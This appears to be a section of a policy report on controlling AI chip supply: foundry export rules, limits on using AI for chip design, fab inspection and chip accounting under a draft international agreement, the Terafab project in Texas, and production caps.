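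The foundry rule's legal status was unclear for a year and a half. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader US plan for controlling AI chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that plan. Tom's Hardware takes this to mean that the government had also dropped the foundry rule. Moolenaar wrote in his letter only that the announcement left it unclear whether TSMC still had to check designers outside China.

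The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 but kept and tightened the foundry checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foundry now needs a licence to ship a data-centre AI chip, whatever the destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. A chip's transistor count is no longer enough to clear a designer from China or other countries where AI chips already need a licence, or from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these places. The rule is in force, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

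The stricter checks would make another order like Sophgo's much harder to place. Neither a Chinese designer nor a shell company in Singapore can rely on a packager's assurance any longer. A front company in an allied country with well-hidden owners could still pass them, at least until the US government examined its application.

The checks also affect companies with no link to China. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any without approved status (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). 이 reports concern that the changes will hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026).

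None of this slows the companies at the centre of the hardware loop. Nvidia, Google and the other leading designers are approved, and approval depends on a company's ownership and conduct, not on how good its next chip is or how much of it AI designed. The bureau says, however, that it may require reports from approved designers who raise national security or foreign policy concerns. It could try to use that power to collect design times or hours of human work per chip, though so far it has designed the system to stop diversion. Refusing approval to a company because its chips were improving too fast would be a much larger step and would probably need a new legal basis.

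### Rules on using AI for chip research

Governments could also restrict the AI used to design chips. No government appears to have adopted a rule specifically on using AI for chip research. The US rules of January 2025 and November 2026 regulate who gets chips and computing power, not what an AI may help to design. The table separates existing practice from what governments or companies would have to add.

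| Option | What exists in late 2026 | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' usage terms | AI companies decide what customers may do with their models | A clause restricting work on advanced AI chips |
| Customer checks | US exporters must ask foreign data centres who owns their customers | Checks on whether a customer designs AI chips, including at AI services |
| Reporting of large workloads | Cloud billing records and software that recognises AI training | A duty to report chip-design work, and a reliable way to recognise it |
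| Licences for specialised models | No US licence rule for model weights since November 2026 | A legal definition of a chip-design model and an agency to license it |

Usage terms would be the quickest to change, because a company can rewrite its own. But they would not cover some of the most important users. OpenAI and Google use their own models to design AI chips, and their customer terms do not bind their own engineers. A government would need to regulate that work directly.

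The November rule provides a partial basis for customer checks. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100s would exceed the threshold. This limit is low for training a leading model but generous for designing chips. If a server with eight H100s can run 20 design agents at once, a data centre below the threshold could run almost 1,900. The rule also does not cover computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres inside the United States.

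The legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. It supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the bureau has authority for every part of the November rule. A limit on using a remote AI model for chip design would raise the same question. A court might treat designs the model returns as controlled technology, but that would not cover a model that only finds errors or suggests experiments.

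Requiring reports of large workloads seems less intrusive, but it depends on someone being able to recognise them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result came from a cooperative setting, and researchers have not systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. Chip design is harder to identify because an AI agent writing code for a circuit uses the hardware in much the same way as one writing code for a website.

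A classifier with 95% accuracy would still produce mostly false alarms if chip design were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 workloads are chip design, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind. It flags 95 of the chip-design workloads and 495 of the others, so only about one flag in six is correct. AI companies could do better by reading what customers ask their models to do, but chip designs are among the most closely guarded trade secrets in the industry. A narrower reporting duty on the few dozen companies that design advanced chips, with penalties for false reports, looks more practical than monitoring everyone's computing. It would miss a secret project, though such a project would still need a foundry to make its chips.

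The case for licensing specialised models is the weakest. Nvidia uses its own models internally, so a rule on sales or exports would not apply to them. A licensing requirement limited to models built for chip design would miss general coding agents such as Codex, which OpenAI used on Jalapeño. A requirement broad enough to include those agents would cover much of the AI industry.

### How the gates hold up as AI improves

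In the near term, AI may make EDA vendors more important. Tom's Hardware describes new agents that run several EDA tools in sequence, analyse the results and try again. An agent that tries a hundred layouts uses the tools far more often than an engineer who tries three. The vendors' licence records could therefore give officials an early sign of how much design work AI is doing.

Over a longer period, AI could help write substitutes for EDA software. Much of an EDA program is difficult but ordinary software, and open alternatives already exist for older processes. The hardest part to replace is the final check before manufacture, because its predictions have to match what happens in a particular fab. Foundries test and certify commercial tools for each new process, and a designer who relies on an uncertified program risks wasting an expensive set of masks. Substitute software for designing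 advanced chips therefore needs the foundry's process design kit and results from real wafers. A software ban will probably become ineffective sooner than a foundry's refusal to make the chips, and sooner still if a Chinese foundry helps test the replacement.

AI cannot work out a foundry's confidential process design kit by reasoning alone, because the kit records measurements. It could help a team adapt a design from one foundry's kit to another's, which would make a single foundry's refusal to work with that team less effective. Theft of a kit would also do damage that lasted at least until the foundry introduced a new process.

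Restricting access to foundries is the control that depends least on the quality of AI, but it only works at fabs whose owners obey the rule. SMIC can still manufacture Huawei's designs on its own production lines. The transistor limit also becomes less restrictive as designs improve. If AI raised the work done per transistor by half, a 30-billion-transistor chip would do what previously took 45 billion. Officials would have to lower the limit periodically to keep it equally restrictive, but the present schedule raises it for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

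A rule against chips "designed by AI" would be harder still to apply. According to Tom's Hardware, Cadence and Synopsys announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had finished hundreds of designs with their AI-assisted tools. A finished layout does not show which parts a person drew, and a foundry can hardly tell whether a faster chip came from an AI agent, a clever engineer or more silicon. To slow all improvement, governments would have to limit the performance of chips, whoever designed them.

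Even a complete freeze on performance per chip would have a limited effect. If chips stopped improving 1.6-fold a year but their number kept growing as before, total computing power would still roughly double every year instead of every seven months. Designs already at the foundry would delay this effect by a year or two, unless the rule covered them too. A freeze would matter much more if AI began to produce large jumps in chip performance, which is the main reason to prepare one in advance.

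### Efficient chips and open tools

Any limit on better chips also limits energy savings. If a new chip does 1.5 times as much work per watt, the low end of OpenAI's claim for Jalapeño, the same work takes a third less electricity. But a data centre with a fixed grid connection can use the saving to do 50% more work. Where power is scarce, a more efficient chip therefore speeds up the loop almost as directly as a faster one, and no foundry rule can allow the energy savings while blocking the extra work. Officials can at least exempt chips for phones, cars and medical devices, which contribute little to AI research. The 2025 EDA curbs made no clear distinction of this kind.

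Open design tools deserve more protection. They let students and small companies design chips without paying for the leading vendors' software, and they let outsiders inspect the results. Some proposals for enforcing limits on AI chips depend on open designs. Ansari cites one that recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open security designs, for the part of a chip that would check whether its owner obeys the rules. Restricting open tools would do little to slow the leading companies, which have commercial software and the foundries' confidential design kits. The tools would become a larger concern if they could produce advanced designs that foundries outside the agreement were willing to manufacture, though manufacturing would still be easier to control than the software.

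## Monitoring chip factories and counting chips

To limit AI chip production, governments need to know how many chips factories make. No international body counts them. US rules require foundries to file quarterly reports, but these do not cover approved designers such as Nvidia and Google, which design most of the world's AI chips.

Since 2024, several research groups have proposed fuller monitoring systems, but no government has adopted one. Most of the proposals would track each chip from the fab to the data centre, because a lost chip is hard to find. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) notes that AI chips look much like other computer hardware from a distance and have no physical feature that would reveal them.

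### Article VI of a draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed legal text for such a system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Like Barnett and colleagues, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their agreement would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

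Article VI covers chip production. Monitoring starts when a fab begins to make a processor or a memory chip. It continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chip is in a data centre that its country has declared. If the technical body cannot track what a plant makes, the plant must stop making AI chips until the body can. The article also allows a cap on yearly output.

The article is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Member countries can normally sell chips to each other as long as the technical body tracks the sale. Equipment sales need the consent of the whole executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block a delivery of ASML machines to the other. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule on the grounds that an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, while a country that left the agreement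 could use its machines to make chips for much longer.

The rule on halting production gives fab owners a strong reason to admit inspectors. It is easy to enforce when the whole plant shuts down, because outsiders can confirm the shutdown. But many leading fabs also make phone and computer chips. If such a plant stopped making only AI chips, inspectors would have to check what the remaining wafers were for, which requires much the same access they had been denied. Governments would then have to close the whole plant or accept weaker evidence.

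Taiwan poses a further problem because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and open to inspection, much as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But their agreement relies on the United States and China each being able to verify compliance independently. China could therefore ask to send its own inspectors into TSMC's fabs, whose methods Chinese chipmakers want to learn.

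The draft leaves three matters to annexes that have yet to be written: what counts as an AI chip, which plants to cover, and how to monitor them.

### Following a chip from the fab to the data centre

A working system would need six steps. The table shows who would supply the records at each step, what inspectors would see, and what companies could keep confidential.

| Step | Who supplies the record | What inspectors see | What can stay confidential |
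|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the plants | Owners of processor, memory and packaging plants | Locations, floor plans and lists of lithography machines | Manufacturing recipes |
| Record wafers started | Fabs | Number of wafers for each type of product | Customers' names, replaced by codes |
| Inspect the plants | Inspectors, with the owner's staff | Machines, stocks and samples of unfinished chips | Machine settings |
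| Reconcile the totals | Fabs, memory makers and packagers | Working processors, memory stacks and finished packages | Prices, and yields if an outside auditor does the sums |
| Give each chip an identity | Test sites | Serial number and chip type | Circuit design |
| Follow it to installation | Every company that handles the chip | Each handover and the final address | What the chip computes |

The easiest step in monitoring chip production is declaring the plants. Scher and Thiergart propose a central register of production sites and count fewer than 20 fabs that make the most advanced AI chips. Governments could check the register against satellite images and toolmakers' delivery records, since ASML knows where it has sent each EUV machine. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to spotting new fabs during construction.

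Fabs already mark each wafer with an identifier and log its movements, so they would only have to pass on a summary to report wafer starts. Inspectors would need some protection against false logs. A camera at the start of the production line could provide a separate count. The fab could also send inspectors a short code calculated from each day's complete log. The code would reveal almost nothing about the log, but if anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the code. Inspectors could then choose a few days at random and read those logs inside the plant.

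Scher and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for AI training data, which inspectors may examine on site but not take away. The same rule would protect most of a fab's secrets, though not its yield, which an inspector can calculate from the number of chips printed and the number that passed their tests. An outside auditor could check the counts instead and report only whether the totals match, but it would be difficult to find an auditor that both Washington and Beijing trust.

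A chip can get its identity when it is first tested, before packaging. A serial number stored in the chip is simple, but someone could copy it to another chip. Ansari describes a possible safeguard that uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, though its security needs more research. Ansari expects a chip registry to require engineering work but no scientific breakthrough.

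After that, each company would sign for the chips it receives and passes on. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, countries would announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Countries would also keep a register of the locations and serial numbers of chips in their larger clusters and update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction. Later, remote location checks could reduce the number of inspection visits.

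Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a data centre lists 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing. This check cannot reveal chips that were never registered. Inspectors would need to use the factories' production figures to find those.

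### A worked example of chip accounting

To make a basic estimate of chip output, inspectors multiply the number of wafers by the dies per wafer and by the yield. They then compare the result with the memory and packaging that the finished processors need.

Suppose a company starts 40,000 wafers a month for one type of AI processor. As in the earlier estimate for EUV machines, each wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of them work, and each processor uses two. Each processor also needs eight stacks of HBM. The last column shows what happens if the company reports a yield of 69.3% instead of 70% and secretly keeps the difference.

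| One year's production | Assumption | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 40,000 a month | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Dies printed | 60 per wafer | 28.8 million | 28.8 million |
| Working dies | 70% (reported as 69.3%) | 20.2 million | 20.0 million |
| Processors | 2 dies each | 10.1 million | 10.0 million |
| HBM stacks needed | 8 per processor | 80.6 million | 79.8 million |

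Misreporting yield by less than one percentage point hides about 100,000 processors, which is 1% of the year's output and enough for a large training cluster. If each processor is twice as fast as an H100, together they could do 10^24 calculations in about an hour and a half. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, would need two years to do that many.

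The memory makers' delivery records make this kind of cheating harder, because they would show that the packaging plant had received the roughly 800,000 HBM stacks that the hidden processors need. To explain the extra stacks, the plant could claim that it had damaged 1% more stacks than it had. Inspectors would notice only if they knew the normal damage rate to within 1% or counted the damaged stacks themselves.

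The comparison with memory records also depends on who controls the companies. TSMC buys HBM from South Korean and American suppliers, so a false report at TSMC would not match the suppliers' books. If one government controlled the processor fab, the memory plant and the packaging plant, it could make all three sets of books agree, and inspectors would have to rely on their own physical counts. China could gain this kind of control as it builds up its memory and packaging industries.

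Diverting processors after packaging would be harder to detect, because they already have their memory. If 2% of packages really fail their final test but the plant reports 3%, about 100,000 complete processors would go uncounted and the memory figures would still match. Inspectors would therefore have to check the rejects as well as the products. They would also have to check the 8.6 million dies that fail earlier, because if 2.3% of those actually worked, they would be enough for another 100,000 processors.

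Unfinished wafers add to the uncertainty. If each wafer spends four months in the fab, 160,000 wafers are in production at any time, enough for about 3.4 million processors. A 3% miscount of these wafers at the end of the year could hide 100,000 processors. Counts are much more reliable if inspectors can match individual wafer numbers against the log.

Inspectors should worry more about small gaps that are always in the same direction than about a larger gap that appears once. If each monthly count is off by about 1% in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the yearly total is typically off by about 0.3%, or 29,000 processors. If every count is 1% too low, the yearly total is also 1% too low.

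### How much access inspectors would need

The proposals differ in how closely inspectors would watch a fab. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Inspectors could also sample chips partway through production to check that they follow the agreed rules, for instance by including a required security feature.

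Machine counts are too imprecise to detect a 1% gap. The earlier estimate implies that 16 EUV machines could print the wafers in the worked example. But that estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, so the 16 machines might print from 240,000 to 960,000 wafers. Counting machines would still help inspectors find a hidden production line or a plant with far more machines than its declared output requires.

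Scher and Thiergart propose closer monitoring, with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits. Inspectors would check that a plant's capacity matches its declaration and that the plant does not make or ship chips without permission. This monitoring could supply the detailed counts that chip accounting needs. It is also the most intrusive option, and Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars trying to deceive the inspectors.

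A treaty could also station inspectors at a factory's gates instead of inside. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors spent up to 13 years at the gates of former missile plants. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and in some cases X-ray it. Keeping inspectors outside would protect a fab's secrets, but chips are much smaller than missiles. The dies for 100,000 processors would fit on 4,800 wafers, which one lorry could easily carry. Gate checks would work only if the inspectors could open containers and read the numbers on the wafers and chips inside.

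*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections. Those three include the proposals by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, but not the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, which requires monitoring at the plants without specifying how. Most of the proposals therefore rely on production figures without explaining how to check them inside the fab.

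Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think that tracking chips from the fab, together with controls on transfers, is technically sufficient for now, mainly because there are so few plants that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They may be right technically, but they do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Inspectors would often have to decide whether a 1% gap was a mistake or a violation, and few governments would close TSMC's plants over a gap that size. A treaty would also need milder responses, such as a recount or more frequent inspections.

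Inspectors could monitor riskier factories more closely. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects some plants more intensively than others. Its inspectors tour the site, agree on a detailed plan, carry out the inspection and review the records. The leading processor fabs, HBM plants and packaging lines would need permanent monitoring. A fab that makes simple chips for cars might need only an occasional visit to confirm that it had not bought more advanced machines.

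### How many chips can be counted today

Outside researchers can already account approximately for most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data covering 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

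These are estimates from public information, not counts of serial numbers. The total nearly matches Epoch AI's estimate of the H100-equivalents companies had sold by the end of 2025, so it probably measures computing power, and the number of physical chips may be quite different.

A chip's owner is also easier to find than its location. Epoch AI has found the facilities that house about three million chips, just 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. A government could learn much more by requiring companies to report where their chips are. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to register all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. They admit that the smaller clusters would be hard to find.

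Even the optimistic estimate would leave a million chips missing, ten times the number hidden in the worked example. Counting new production could not locate them, but they would matter less as the total grew. At the current growth rate, tracked chips would supply about 91% of the world's computing power after two years.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts for nuclear material. Inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived and subtract what left. If the result differs from the stock they count, they investigate. Scher and colleagues note that the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities. Its equipment includes more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents.

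In some ways, chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Far fewer sites make advanced chips than handle nuclear material. Every wafer and chip can have its own number, whereas a plant that dissolves nuclear fuel has to measure liquids. A lost chip also becomes less useful within a few years as faster ones replace it, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years.

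Unlike nuclear material, a chip emits no radiation for a border detector to pick up. Its function is also hard to tell from the outside. One chip package can have many times the computing power of another the same size, and a chip for a phone may come from the same production line as one for AI. Scher and colleagues reply that today's AI chips are recognisable by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could confirm this by running a standard speed test on a sample, which would reveal less about the design than cutting the chips open. But designers could change these features, and an AI chip that used ordinary memory would escape the HBM check.

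Inspectors also cannot calculate what a new chip's yield should be, whereas nuclear inspectors can calculate roughly how much plutonium a reactor's used fuel should contain. Yield depends on the chip's design, the manufacturing process and the fab's experience. The company knows the yield best and has commercial reasons to keep it secret.

The importance of a given gap also changes over time. A kilogram of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is now, but if chips improve 1.6-fold a year, 100,000 chips made in two years' time will have about 2.6 times as much computing power as 100,000 made today. The permitted error should therefore be set in computing power rather than number of chips. Otherwise, an inspection system could miss more computing power every year while still meeting its target.

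Ansari adds that the nuclear system took decades to build and depends on the consent of the countries it inspects. It is designed to make cheating likely to leave evidence, not to make it impossible. Ansari recommends the same standard for chips. This standard suits chip accounting well because a government that hid 100,000 processors from one set of records would also have to explain the missing memory, the false test results and the empty places in the wafer log.

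### Strain from faster change

Chip accounting is most reliable when a fab makes the same product for years. If AI speeds up chip development, fabs will spend more of their time on new products with changing yields. Suppose yield on a new chip rises steadily from 40% to 70% over a year, and inspectors update their figure once a quarter. The true yield will then be almost four percentage points higher, on average, than their figure. At 120,000 wafers a quarter, inspectors would undercount production by 135,000 processors each quarter, more than the year's diversion in the earlier example. If AI cuts the rise to six months, the quarterly undercount doubles to 270,000.

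Inspectors could avoid having to estimate yield by counting dies as they pass or fail their tests. They would need access to the test machines' records and some way to confirm the results, perhaps by retesting a random sample of rejects. This would make test sites as important to the monitoring system as fabs. Both governments would also have to trust the test software, which changes with each new chip.

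Inspections would become harder to staff as the number of fabs grew. To keep three inspectors on duty around the clock, an agency needs about 15 people per site. For 20 fabs that is 300 people, not counting those needed for memory and packaging plants. If the number of fabs doubled every year, the agency would need 2,400 inspectors after three years. The inspectors would need to understand chipmaking well enough to notice something wrong, and the new fabs would be trying to hire the same people.

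New fabs could be easier to inspect than old ones. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA gives builders of nuclear plants guidelines on designing for inspection. A new fab could likewise be built with cameras, sealed storage for rejects and a separate room for reading logs. Governments could require these features before approving the delivery of lithography machines, so that no fab could begin production before inspectors were ready.

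Automation would take away one of the inspectors' best sources of information, the people who work in the fab. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to work well, because a large secret operation needs many people to keep quiet. If AI and robots ran most of a fab, few employees would know enough to report a violation. The plant might keep more complete records than today's fabs, but its owner would control the software that wrote them. Inspectors would have to depend more on their own cameras, seals and counts.

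## Limiting new chip factories and capping output

Companies need land, permits, water, electricity and usually some public money to build a fab, so governments already influence how fast chip production can grow. Most now use that influence to speed up construction. A government that wanted to slow the chip production loop could hold back new fabs, or it could let companies build them and cap their output. Holding back new fabs takes three to five years to reduce the supply of compute. A production cap can work within months, but it leaves idle factories that a country could switch back on if it abandoned the cap.

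### What governments already decide

In the United States, counties and cities review building plans and set property taxes, while state agencies issue permits for air pollution, wastewater and the use of rivers and reservoirs. Electricity regulators decide who pays for new power lines. The federal government offers grants and tax credits and sometimes buys shares in companies.

Regulators can usually attach conditions to a permit only if they serve the permit's purpose. An agency that permits a fab's gas generators can demand records of the fuel they burn, but it would probably need a new law to demand a count of the chips the fab makes. A subsidy is a contract, so officials can ask for anything the company will accept in return for the money.

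The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the main US subsidy law for chip factories, already bars companies that take its grants from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. Owning shares in a chipmaker could give a government more say, including access to production figures and a vote on new plants. But when the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, it agreed to be a passive investor and took no seat on the board.

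Texas used permits to get information quickly in 2026. On 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the grid operator had finished an audit. His conditions for data centres include reporting all the electricity and water they use, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Abbott Directs TCEQ to Freeze All Data Center Permits* (2026). By 5 November, 93% of companies had answered the grid operator's request for information, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The agency resumed its reviews less than three months after the order and soon issued at least one permit, for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The freeze did not cover chip factories, but a state could use the same method with them.

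*Proposed rule could limit Texans' voice on pollution permits* (Martinez, 2026) describes a proposal to let states decide how much notice and input residents get before regulators rule on minor pollution permits. A state that wants investment could then approve more projects before anyone had time to ask for conditions.

### Terafab on paper and on the ground

Terafab, the chip plant that Elon Musk's SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas, has already gone through several of these decisions. The site is in Grimes County, a rural area northwest of Houston with about 34,000 people. The plant would make processors for Tesla's humanoid robots and self-driving cars, and for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*.

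The published cost figures cover different amounts of construction. In August the companies announced an initial investment of $16.8 billion. *SpaceX wins Texas tax breaks for chip project, ahead of record IPO* (Khaleej Times, 2026) gives $55 billion for the initial investment and up to $119 billion for the full project. *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant* (Leinfelder, 2026) explains that the highest figure is for all four phases. The $16.8 billion is probably the first part of the $55 billion.

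In return for tax relief, Grimes County requires SpaceX to invest at least $5 billion and create 1,800 jobs, according to KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026). The minimum investment is less than a third of what SpaceX has announced for the first stage alone.

The project's stated aim is to produce 1 terawatt of computing power a year, which means that a year's output of chips would draw 1 terawatt of electricity when running. That is about twice the average consumption of the United States. If each AI processor and its share of the server draws two kilowatts, meeting that aim would require 500 million processors a year.

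By the earlier estimate, one EUV machine supports about 300,000 finished processors a year, so Terafab would need roughly 1,700 machines. That is more than four times as many as ASML will have delivered in total by the end of 2026. Even if each machine could support twice as many processors, Terafab would need more than twice as many EUV machines as now exist. Tom's Hardware notes that the companies have not said when they expect to need a terawatt a year. Officials should treat the terawatt figure as an ambition and judge the plant by the machines it orders.

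Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports that Musk hopes to reach volume production at Terafab by the third quarter of 2028. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and said it had "big error bars". KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* gives a construction window of 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028, so meeting his target would require the plant to produce chips in volume before the window closes. At TSMC's usual pace, a plant begun in December 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

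Very little of Terafab exists yet. County officials are still reviewing permits and describe the filing as a step towards breaking ground, according to KXXV, although its headline reports that SpaceX is breaking ground. SpaceX has also applied to build a concrete-mixing plant near the site. It broke ground on a smaller research facility in Austin in April, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

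The companies may not have settled on a manufacturing process either. Intel joined the project in April and offered its ability to design, make and package chips. Tom's Hardware expects the first stage to use Intel's 14A process. But in October, Musk confirmed that SpaceX was also talking to TSMC. Unless Terafab develops its own process, it will depend on Intel or TSMC for the knowledge to run its machines, so a government that can restrict that company can also restrict Terafab.

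### Where Texas could have asked for production figures

At several points, officials could have asked for production figures in return for approval or funding. The conditions in the last column of the table are hypothetical.

| Decision | Progress by early December 2026 | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| County tax agreement | Commissioners approved it on 3 June | Payments that depend on the number of wafers, with records open to audit |
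| School-tax relief of $1.66 billion | Two school boards voted for it on 14 July, with a second vote to follow | Relief only while the plant reports its output |
| State grant of $30 million | The governor announced it on 6 August | Repayment if the company withholds production figures |
| Building permits | The county is reviewing SpaceX's plans | Room for cameras and sealed storage, if a law requires it |
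| Air and water permits | SpaceX plans to use gas generators and reservoir water | Metered records of fuel and water, as a rough check on output |

The county agreement was the earliest opportunity to limit the plant's output. SpaceX will pay $10 million soon after signing and $20 million a year for 35 years in place of property tax, about $700 million in all. This is a large sum for a county that had budgeted for $38 million in total revenue. The obligations that KEDT and Khaleej Times describe concern investment, jobs and infrastructure. Because the payment stays the same whatever the plant makes, the county has no financial reason to track how many chips it produces.

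A payment of about $42 per wafer would have raised the same $20 million a year if the plant started 40,000 wafers a month. The county would have needed to see the plant's production records to collect it. Its income would have fallen if the plant opened late or made less than planned, so commissioners might also have wanted a fixed minimum.

The school-tax relief comes closer to this arrangement. Leinfelder reports that its value would change with the scale of the project, so officials will need some account of what SpaceX builds. They could have asked for that account to include wafer starts. The school boards had another chance to ask for this at the second vote, which was due after SpaceX and the state had approved the final agreements.

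But a rural county is poorly placed to regulate the world's chip supply. David Tullos, the only commissioner to vote against the deal, said it had felt more like "a capitulation" than a negotiation. If the county had insisted on production reports, SpaceX could have looked for another county. State aid is a stronger basis for conditions, but the grant described in Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* equals less than 0.2% of the initial investment, so threatening to withdraw it would put little pressure on SpaceX.

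The federal government could ask for more than a state can, because a company couldn't avoid federal terms by building in another state. In 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25% to 35%. If all of Terafab's initial investment qualified, the credit would be worth almost $6 billion. Congress could limit the credit to companies that report their output, which would cover every new American fab whose owner wanted the credit.

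Governments can set conditions much more easily before they sign an agreement than after. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised a moratorium on new data centres and has sought the release of his office's correspondence with Musk's companies. She could be stricter about Terafab's remaining permits, but the county has already signed away its main leverage until about 2061.

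### One site for the whole chip

Usually one company designs an AI chip, another makes it and a third supplies its memory, so inspectors can compare their records. But Terafab would put processors, memory, packaging and testing on one campus, and its owners would also design and use many of the chips.

Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and chips would make fewer trips on which they could disappear. But inspectors would have no invoices from an independent memory maker to help them detect a false report, so they would have to count the memory, processors and rejects themselves. Suppliers of blank wafers could provide one outside figure, the number of wafers delivered, and a fab cannot start more wafers than it has received.

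Current US rules could also miss much of what the plant makes. The foundry checks apply when a manufacturer makes chips for another company, and export controls apply when a chip leaves the country. A company that designs a chip, makes it and installs it in its own American data centre might trigger neither. Lawyers could argue over whether SpaceX, Tesla and the legal entity that runs the plant count as one company. A duty to report output would have to cover chips a company makes for itself.

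Orbital data centres would be hard to inspect. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, which is impossible if the chips are on a satellite. Launches are hard to hide, and inspectors could record each chip beforehand, but after launch they could not check what the chips were doing or switch them off by hand.

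The companies also expect a single site to shorten the production cycle, since unfinished chips would no longer travel between factories. If they are right, each round of the hardware loop would take less time, and governments would have less warning before new chips came into use.

### How a production cap would work

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how governments could set up a production cap. The cap is part of a proposed "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the largest AI training runs. Co-author Joep Meindertsma belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt.

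Under one proposal, governments would first define a high-performance AI chip by its computing power, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out of memory) or score on a standard test such as MLPerf. Producing countries would agree on quotas, perhaps through an alliance of chip producers, and divide them among their manufacturers. A company would need a licence to produce more than a set amount. It would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof log, which inspectors would compare with the fab's output and shipments.

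A company that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could face fines or lose its licence. Governments could also cut it off from lithography machines, materials and design software. This last penalty is probably the strongest, because a fab that loses its suppliers eventually has to stop production. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles change.

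Three existing or past systems have been proposed as models for capping chip output, and each also shows how a quota can go wrong. One is the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production limits for controlled medicines, which are based on expected medical need. During the shortage of attention-deficit drugs, US regulators said in 2023 that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of what their 2022 quotas allowed. Patients went without medicine even though the total limit was high enough, partly because some companies did not use their share. A chip regulator would need a way to take back unused quota during the year.

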